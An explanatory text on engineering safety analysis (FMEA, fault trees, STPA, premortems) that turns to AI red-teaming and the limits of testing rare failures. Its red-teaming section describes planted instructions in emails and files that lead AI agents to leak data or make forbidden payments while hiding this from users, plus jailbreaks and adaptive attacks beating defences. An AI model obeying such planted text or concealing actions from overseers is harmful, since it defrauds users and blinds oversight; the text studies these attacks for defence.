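- Do its bad answers follow a pattern?
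- Does it give the same answer when it receives the same input again?
- Can a small change in the input greatly change the answer?
- Does it take account of uncertain inputs, and report how sure it is?
- Does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the edge of its operating domain?

For the software that classifies collisions, the fourth question might lead an analyst to discover that a slightly weaker signal from the bumper changes the classification from "frontal impact" to "side impact". The last question might lead the analyst to consider a pedestrian thrown into the taxi's path by another car, if the training data included nothing like it. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that the list of questions is exhaustive, but it is a better starting point than the single entry "software fails", which gives a designer nothing to work on.

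### Fault trees: failures in combination

The disaster at the top of the taxi's fault tree is that it drags a person it has hit. The analyst joins the possible causes with "gates". An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must be present, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A simple tree for the taxi might look like this:

- A person is under the taxi, AND
- the taxi moves, because
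  - both contact sensors are silent, so the software does not know that there was a collision, OR
  - the software detects the collision but classifies it as minor and pulls over, OR
  - the remote worker orders the taxi to pull over.

The first branch is the double failure missing from the FMEA worksheet. Suppose each sensor is out of action on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors are out on one trip in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

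Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as mud on the bumper or a bad batch of connectors. Let p be the chance that a given sensor fails and β the share of its failures that have a common cause. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 51 in a million

The common cause makes a double failure about 50 times as likely, even though 95% of failures are still independent. Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. It also shows why adding more of the same safeguard can waste money. If all failures were independent, a third sensor would cut the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. With a shared cause that disables all three, it cuts the risk only from 51 in a million to 50. A different type of sensor, mounted somewhere else, would probably help much more.

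The result depends almost entirely on β, usually the number engineers know least about. It is about 11 in a million if β is 1% and about 101 in a million if β is 10%. For this taxi, even 10% may be too low, because the software needs the sensors only after a collision, and a hard enough blow to the bumper can break both.

A fault tree can also help designers decide what to fix first. Suppose the software wrongly classifies 1 in 100 collisions of this kind as minor. The second branch is then about 200 times as likely as the first, so the designers should improve the software before they buy better sensors.

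But software failures are systematic, so the program might misjudge one type of collision every time. The figure of 1 in 100 would then describe how often that type happens, which engineers may not know. AECL left software errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree, so it did not have to estimate their probability.

### Harm without a broken part

FMEA and fault trees work best when engineers can work out a system's behavior from the behavior of its parts. According to Leveson and Thomas, this requires that the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and not affect each other through feedback loops. Engineers must also be able to study the parts' interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas think these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical machines, but often don't for systems that rely on software.

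One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

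STPA, which Leveson developed in the early 2000s, is meant to catch this type of problem. The analyst treats safety as a matter of control. Something must keep the system out of dangerous states, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether because a part broke or for some other reason.

### STPA in four steps

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured person or a blocked street, and the hazards that could lead to them. Two hazards for the taxi are making harmful contact with a person and standing in the path of traffic. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and advise against naming any component in them, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" at this stage will tend to overlook other causes. The analyst also negates each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the taxi must not make harmful contact with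 a person."

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The company that runs the taxi sets rules for the remote worker, the remote worker instructs the driving software, and the software commands the steering, motor and brakes. Information about speed, impacts and surroundings flows back up.

For every decision, the analyst asks what information it requires and where that information comes from. To decide whether to pull over, the software needs information about whether the taxi can move safely. The taxi's cameras cover the road around it, but no sensor covers the space underneath.

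Missing feedback seems to be a common discovery at this stage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a control structure with only four boxes, drawn for one of Google's software systems. The analysts immediately noticed that one controller received too little information for the decisions it had to make. Holthaus says that developers usually design the command path carefully but spend much less time, if any, on the feedback path.

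In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the command to pull over |
|---|---|
| The software does not give the command | After a minor scrape, the taxi stays in a fast lane and a lorry hits it |
| The software gives the command | The taxi pulls over while a person is under it |
| The software gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The taxi pulls over after its passengers have started to get out |
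| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The taxi stops halfway to the kerb, across a cycle lane |

The analyst must state the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe a navy pilot who, following instructions for a test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. Choosing the missile with the clearest shot is sensible in combat but not in a test. Similarly, pulling over is right after most minor collisions but dangerous if a person is under the taxi.

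The last step is to work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), by Falzone and Treynor Sloss, published by USENIX, sorts the possibilities into four groups. For the taxi, they would look like this:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The software has a rule that it should pull over after every side impact.
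- The controller gets wrong feedback, or none. No sensor looks under the taxi.
- The command never arrives. The remote worker orders the taxi to stay put, but the radio link is down.
- The machinery responds wrongly. The software commands the taxi to stay put, but the brake slips on a hill.

Incorrect feedback led to a significant outage at Google in 2021. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low and, as designed, used it to calculate a new quota, which was far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone, and the cut caused the outage.

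The analyst uses the scenarios to write requirements. One might be that after any contact with a person, the taxi must not move until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The designers could add a sensor under the floor, or have the remote worker ask a bystander to look. Either choice adds new commands and feedback, and the analyst has to repeat the steps for those. A taxi that waits for a remote worker is also more likely to block the road, the other hazard on the list.

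This example is easy in hindsight, because anyone who knows that a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 will write "while a person is under it" in the second row. The table prompts the analyst to ask when pulling over would do harm, but the analyst still has to think of the answer. In 2022, an analyst might have written "while a cyclist is alongside" and moved on to the next command. A thoughtful analyst could also have found the right answer with FMEA by ignoring the rule that commands are always correct. The advantage of STPA is that it requires the analyst to ask the question for every command, including those that seem harmless.

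### A road-vehicle standard for hazards without faults

The car industry's standard for this type of hazard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk that remains when nothing is faulty, because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. An older standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, so an engineer using it would ask what happens if the taxi's pull-over function breaks. Under ISO 21448, the engineer would ask in what conditions the function does harm while working as designed.

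The newer standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are expected to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones so they can address those too. The scenario with a person under the taxi is unknown until somebody writes it down. Developers cannot count the remaining unknown scenarios, so they have to argue from their analysis and tests that the remaining risk is low enough.

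### How much do analysts find?

If these methods were fully reliable, two competent teams analysing the same system would produce much the same list of failures. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups of staff from the same UK hospital trust separately use FMEA to analyse the use of two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures appeared on both groups' lists. Hospital staff may have less practice with it than aerospace engineers, but that is still a poor result for a method meant to be systematic.

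An overlap that small suggests that both groups missed a lot. Suppose two teams each list 50 failures, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 85. The second team found 15 of the first team's 50, or 30%. If it also found about 30% of all failures, the total is about 167, and about 82 are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures.

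This matters for comparisons with STPA, because a second team may find new problems whatever method it uses. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that the older methods had found and many more, often involving software, and that STPA took less time and money. They also report that in some cases, only the analysts using STPA found the cause of an accident that had already happened but that none of the analysts knew about. This would be strong evidence, because the analysts could not have relied on hindsight, but the claim comes from the method's developers, who mainly cite presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

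The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger evaluation, reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and tried it on real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The experts then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had emerged in operation, which neither group had known about. The experts had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

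This is better evidence than most, but it has limits. About 20 FAA experts took part, along with colleagues from the other agencies, and the published findings come from surveys of the participants. The exercise did not cover a full certification project. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods, but they already knew about the crashes. A fairer test would have new teams re-examine the same systems using FMEA and count the flaws they found.

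Sulaman, Beer and colleagues got a more even result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), when they applied both methods to a collision-avoidance system for cars. Each method found hazards of every type considered. FMEA found more hazards involving failed components, while STPA found more involving software errors and slightly more involving interactions between components. The study covered only one system, but it casts doubt on the claim that STPA always catches everything the older methods do.

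The best-known figures from industry come from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot there in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose discovery in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But people with an interest in the project made this judgement in hindsight, when it is easier to see how a defect led to an outage. According to the USENIX article, later analyses at Google each took only weeks of engineers' time and together produced hundreds of scenarios, which teams could address before any outage.

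### Long lists and scarce experts

STPA can produce more results than analysts can handle. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) covers the introduction of electric air taxis in the United Kingdom. The analysts identified 317 unsafe control actions, too many to study in full, so they ranked them and took only 110 to the final step. Those 110 led to 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. The analysts ranked these as well, which left 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which exposed gaps in existing aviation rules and procedures.

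Finding 56 gaps is useful, but the analysts never worked out the causes of the other 207 unsafe control actions. STPA lets analysts list hazards without estimating probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them. But when the list is too long to finish, someone has to decide what matters most, and a serious failure can be left out because it seemed unlikely or minor. In the terms used earlier, that failure would be listed but ignored.

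STPA also seems to depend heavily on who does it. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator and has limited success without one. Many published STPA studies in aerospace are incomplete, and independent experts have not validated them. The final step, writing scenarios, causes particular trouble. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can see where a scenario is missing.

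Training more people is slow. According to Holthaus, Google's three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems.

Companies may also have a reason to avoid a method that finds more problems. Participants in the FAA project pointed out that a company that finds extra problems with a new method has little incentive to tell the regulator. Reporting them could delay approval and bring more scrutiny than a rival faces after a conventional analysis. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every applicant to use the same kind of analysis.

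For now, aviation mostly uses STPA as an addition to existing methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) describes AIR6913, a guidance document on using STPA alongside the standard safety assessment for civil aircraft. This seems right given the evidence. Engineers have decades of failure rates for valves and connectors, which FMEA and fault trees use well. STPA doesn't estimate how likely two sensors are to fail together, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a third is worth buying. But meaningful failure rates are rarely available for software and the people who supervise it, so there it is more useful to use STPA to ask when a correct command would do harm.

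### What the analyst leaves out

With all three methods, analysts search only what they have put into their model of the system. An FMEA worksheet has a row for each part of the taxi, so it has no row for a pedestrian. A fault tree contains only the disaster that analysts chose to put at the top and the causes they thought of. In STPA, analysts consider only the commands in the control structure and the circumstances they think of.

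Some mistakes in the model do little damage. Leveson and Thomas explain that if an analyst mislabels a command as feedback, the same problem will usually turn up in the next step, when the analyst asks what happens if that feedback is missing or late. Leaving something out is more serious. They note that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two things are or how a fire would spread. The taxi's diagram would therefore look the same whether or not a person was under the floor. That possibility would have to come from outside the diagram, perhaps from a paramedic who has treated people trapped under cars.

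More data would not remove the problem. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that a practical dataset cannot cover every event in a physical environment, because the possibilities are usually unbounded. They describe their own classification of AI systems, like all models, as "necessarily incomplete".

A team that has filled in every cell of a worksheet can easily believe it has considered everything, when it has considered only what the worksheet lists. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down their assumptions and any losses they have deliberately excluded. The taxi's analysts might write that they assumed nobody can fit under the vehicle, and a mechanic who read that could tell them whether it was true.

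## What do premortems and red teams find, and what do they miss?

People who read an incomplete list of failures seldom notice how much is missing. Premortems and red teams are two ways to look for the missing failures. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. A red team tries to make the system fail.

### Out of sight, out of mind

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran the best-known test of this blind spot. They showed students a fault tree of why a car will not start (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The full tree had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed, and the instructions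 warned them that the remaining ones probably did not cover everything.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism). Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They gave most of the missing probability to the named branches that remained, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

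| Who saw the shortened tree | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", shortened tree | What it should have been | Share of missing probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

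The mechanics were professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems harsh, since they moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other" and students moved only 16% for the same tree. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but did not fully correct for the omissions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a similar result among hospitality managers, who moved very little to "all other" when shown a tree with six of its twelve causes removed.

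Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. People may simply not think of the missing causes. They may count them under a remaining branch, such as treating a bad ignition cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The second explanation would be fairly harmless, since the failure would still be counted. But it cannot explain why, in a follow-up to the original experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all.

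Experts can also be badly overconfident about the size of a danger. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. Slovic and colleagues also quote 1962 research on flood plains, which found that managers treated the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

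A simple remedy is to ask people what they do not know. Fox, Sloman and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence. When they had people list the unknowns before judging their own answers to trivia questions, overconfidence fell, mainly in subjects where people had been overconfident to begin with. But trivia questions have known answers, and a robot designer who tries to list the unknowns will run into the same difficulty as the mechanics.

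### How a premortem works

In a premortem, as Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a project premortem*, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly and asks what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique.

The manager of the warehouse robots might tell the team that it is a year from now and the company has scrapped the robots after a serious accident. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would usually be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the manager, until nobody has any left. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

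Much of a premortem's benefit is probably social. Pointing out a flaw is the goal of the exercise, whereas at an ordinary meeting the same remark might sound like an attack on a colleague. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project, in which a team member who had been silent said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The laptop problem was an unknown known, and premortems seem well suited to finding those. They cannot uncover something that nobody in the room knows, which is a good reason for the warehouse manager to invite the cleaning contractor.

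A team that runs out of reasons could use Slovic and colleagues' list of ways experts overlook disasters. The list includes failing to see how the parts of a system affect each other, and failing to anticipate that one cause could make several parts fail. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The list also includes failing to anticipate how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly damage went up. The warehouse team might ask whether workers who know the robots always brake will start stepping in front of them.

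### The 30% claim and better evidence

Supporters of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. The figure comes from Klein's article, where he writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His source is *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

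As Collins points out, the 1989 experiments do not support the word "correctly". People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. They also varied the timing of the event (past or future) separately from its certainty, and found that certainty strongly affected the explanations while timing had little influence. Instead of asking a team to look back on an imagined failure, a leader might do just as well to say "this project is going to fail" and ask why.

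Extra reasons are useful only if some of them are new. If a team lists 26 reasons for failure instead of 20, but the extra six are all variations on "the software crashes", it has gained very little. A single new reason, such as a wet floor, could be more useful than all six.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan, asking 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had overrated the plan, which a drop in confidence can't show.

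The strongest evidence for premortems comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), because it checked people's answers against real events. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. They had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a historical project, so the researchers knew which nasty surprises had occurred. Teams that used a premortem named those surprises more often than teams that brainstormed. They also listed more risks that judges, who did not know which method a team had used, rated both creative and plausible. However, the study had only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on the same scenario.

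Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found mixed support for premortems in experiments with students. Among 53 students who reviewed a plan for handling a security breach at their university, imagining failure lowered confidence, while imagining success did not. Among 43 others, groups did no better or worse than people working alone, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

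Premortems may also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they tended to blame the failure on causes such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

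The finding comes from individuals thinking about their own performance, so it may not apply to engineering teams. Designers may need to hear about outside causes, since a robot can be built to cope with a wet floor. But a team may list the weather, the suppliers and the cleaners and leave out its own rushed testing. A leader could guard against this by asking everyone to include at least one reason that is the team's fault.

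Organisations that use premortems tend to praise them. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from a group of contractors that work on US nuclear sites, says that the technique greatly improved risk identification at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Miller, writing for the Atlantic Council, led a red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, and recalls that the team learned something new from every premortem in a couple of dozen reviews. Miller's experience is encouraging, but almost any hour of frank discussion will teach people something. The case for premortems rests more on their low cost than on this evidence, since an hour of a team's time is much cheaper than a recall.

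### A red team that won too quickly

Miller learned about premortems from Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general better known for winning a war game he was apparently supposed to lose.

American war-gamers of the Cold War used red for the side that played the Soviet Union, and "red team" came to mean any group that imitates an opponent. In the summer of 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare, which combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by thousands of troops. Van Riper commanded the red force, which represented a hostile country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. Within minutes he had sunk more than a dozen simulated warships, including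 an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet, continued the exercise, and restricted what the red force could do, for example by limiting when it could fire on approaching aircraft. Van Riper stepped down as the red force's leader partway through in protest. The blue side won, and senior officers said that the exercise had validated their ideas. Micah Zenko, who tells the story in *Red Team* (2015), reports that the command later acknowledged in its own account that the restrictions had ensured the result.

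The organisers had a reasonable case for restarting the exercise, but not for announcing that the concepts had passed. Thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse other operations, and it would have been wasteful to send them home because the simulated fleet had been sunk. Some critics also argue that Van Riper's attack relied on unrealistic features of the simulation, which would be a reason to repeat the attack in a better one. In the terms used for earlier disasters, the red team turned an unlisted failure into a listed one, and the organisers then ignored it.

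### How an AI red team works

AI developers borrowed the term "red team" partly through computer security, where companies had long hired people to break into their own systems. Suppose the warehouse company wants to test the AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and places orders.

The red team begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they can do and which outcomes count as harmful. It might consider a dishonest supplier who can send emails but cannot change the agent's software, and define harm as any order above $10,000 without a manager's approval. The person doesn't have to be malicious, and Microsoft's red team also considers ordinary users who cause harm by accident.

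The team and the company then agree on what the team can access. If the team has only an email account, its results show what a stranger could do. If it can also read the agent's instructions and logs, it will probably find more flaws in the same time, including ones that a stranger would need months or an insider's help to find.

The team then makes its attempts and records them so that it can repeat them. It should work on a copy of the system that can't spend real money, since some safety tests have caused harm. In Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents' tools were entirely simulated, so an agent that tried to send money didn't send any. The testers accepted that this made the tests somewhat less realistic.

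Scoring an agent's safety is hard, partly because refusing is the right response to some tasks and a failure on others. Seah and colleagues gave two AI models 158 tasks, in English and eight other languages, and scored each result pass or fail. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse, and doing even part of the job counted as a fail. In other tasks, the user's request was harmless but a file contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a third party. The agent failed if it either obeyed that instruction or refused the user's request. Without the rule against refusing, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. A third set of tasks had no attacker. For instance, a user might ask the agent to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts, and a safe agent would ask which one.

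In the tasks with unclear requests, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools. A low pass rate might therefore mean that an agent was unskilled rather than dangerous, and a developer could raise the score by making the agent more competent without making it any more careful.

Seah and colleagues used people and two other AI models as judges and measured how often they disagreed. Automated judges need checking because their false alarms can outnumber real findings when few attempts succeed. The same could happen with the reports to the nuclear regulator.

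After scoring, the company repairs what it can. It might retrain the model, add a filter or stop the agent from placing large orders. The red team then retests with the attempts that worked before and new ones designed to get around the repair. Repeating only the old attempts would show whether the company has blocked those particular emails, but not whether a dishonest supplier could succeed by rewording them.

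### People and programs as attackers

A red team can consist of people, programs or both. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one AI model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, in more conversations than a team of people could have written and read in a reasonable time.

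*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a site that hosts AI hacking challenges. Only about 5% of users automated any attacks, but automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The gap may partly reflect skill, because people who write their own attack programs are probably better hackers. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

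Programs are good at trying many variations of an idea, but somebody must first decide what would count as harm. Microsoft's team tested how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, and judging its answers requires knowledge of people as much as software. Harms that depend on local language or culture raise the same difficulty, which is one reason Seah and colleagues used native speakers.

### What red teams have found

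*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) summarises more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team since 2021. The team concluded that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that testers should examine the whole product instead of the model alone. In one video-processing application, the weak point was an outdated software component, an ordinary security flaw that a team testing only the model would have missed. These are practitioners' conclusions, though, and the team does not give a failure rate that can be compared with another company's.

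*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition with prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their own rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for instance by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 1 in 30.

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 30 chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts are not independent, so Zou and colleagues also selected strong attacks from the competition and ran them against 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the situations tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a company could not rely on a second model to catch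 the first one's mistakes. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

The rate of 1 in 30 combines attempts by experts and beginners who were all trying to cause a failure, so it doesn't measure the risk to a typical user. A skilled criminal might get an agent to break a rule within an hour, while an agent that reads only honest emails might never break one in this way.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a newer competition, which focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and documents. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's reply to its user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed sometimes, but the rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the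 same simple assumption of independent attempts, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different, but the spread shows that designers can make a large difference, even if they can't get the rate to zero.

Requiring the attack to be hidden is a good test, because many companies rely on people reading an agent's reports to catch problems. If the warehouse's agent places a fraudulent order and reports only that it has filed the supplier's email, a manager who reads every report will see nothing wrong.

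### Does a clean result mean anything?

A successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was tired, unskilled or looking in the wrong place. Even thousands of trials without a failure cannot rule out a rare one.

Anthropic built filters to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical and other weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive one and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the versions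 differed, the public result did not strictly contradict the earlier one, but anyone who had taken the 3,000 hours as evidence about the filters in general would have been too confident.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) suggests that weak tests often make defences look stronger than they are. It examined 12 published defences for AI models. Attacks had almost never succeeded against most of them in the original tests, which mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A designer who tests a repair only against the attacks that prompted it makes the same mistake as the original testers.

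Critics also complain that "red-teaming" has no agreed meaning. A company could truthfully say it red-teamed its product whether it gave ten employees an afternoon to do it or paid specialists for three months. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared published exercises and found that they differed widely in their aims, methods and what happened to the results. They warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

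It would make more sense to standardise what red teams report than which attacks they use, because developers could train their systems to resist a standard list of attacks and little else. A buyer could learn a good deal from a report that gave the threat model, the testers' access, the hours they spent, what they found and what the developer left unrepaired. Seah and colleagues said their main purpose was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, which suggests that governments are still far from agreeing on a standard.

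Coverage is a harder problem because nobody knows how many flaws a system has, so nobody can say what fraction a red team has found. Two teams could work separately and compare their findings, as the two groups of hospital staff did with FMEA. But red-teamers learn many of their tricks from the same competitions and papers, so a large overlap might show only that they think alike.

The threat model also limits what a red team finds. A red team that imitates a dishonest supplier has little reason to test what happens when an honest one starts quoting prices per pallet instead of per box. The agent might then order 40 times too much without anyone attacking it. Most published AI red-teaming concerns deliberate misuse, so a company that wants to prevent accidents should ask testers to act like confused customers, careless colleagues and suppliers with errors in their spreadsheets.

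Microsoft's team replies to such criticisms that no system will ever be completely secure, and that repeated testing and repair are meant to make attacks more expensive. People already judge safes this way. A TL-30 rating means that a safe has withstood experts with common tools for 30 minutes of working time, not that burglars cannot open it. The argument works well for deliberate attacks, because attackers may give up when a break-in takes more money or effort than it is worth. It works much less well for accidents, because hazards such as a wet floor can arise without anyone spending money or effort to create them.

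## What can testing show about very rare failures?

A red team that finds nothing has proved little. But if a system completes enough trials under the conditions of real use without failing, an engineer can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Showing that failures are very rare, however, takes an enormous number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose the warehouse robot has a chance p of hitting someone on any trip. If p is the same on every trip and the trips are independent, the chance that it completes n trips without hitting anyone is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the engineer looks for the p that satisfies

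(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". After 3,000 trips without a collision, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the robot hits someone on no more than 1 trip in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trips are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million trips without a collision. If there is a single collision in n trips, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

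### How far must a driverless car go?

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The answer is about 275 million miles, which is roughly 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

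Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody dies. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of going 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

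Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first figure. It reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It did so by running a taxi service, so it gathered most of the evidence after its cars had begun carrying the public.

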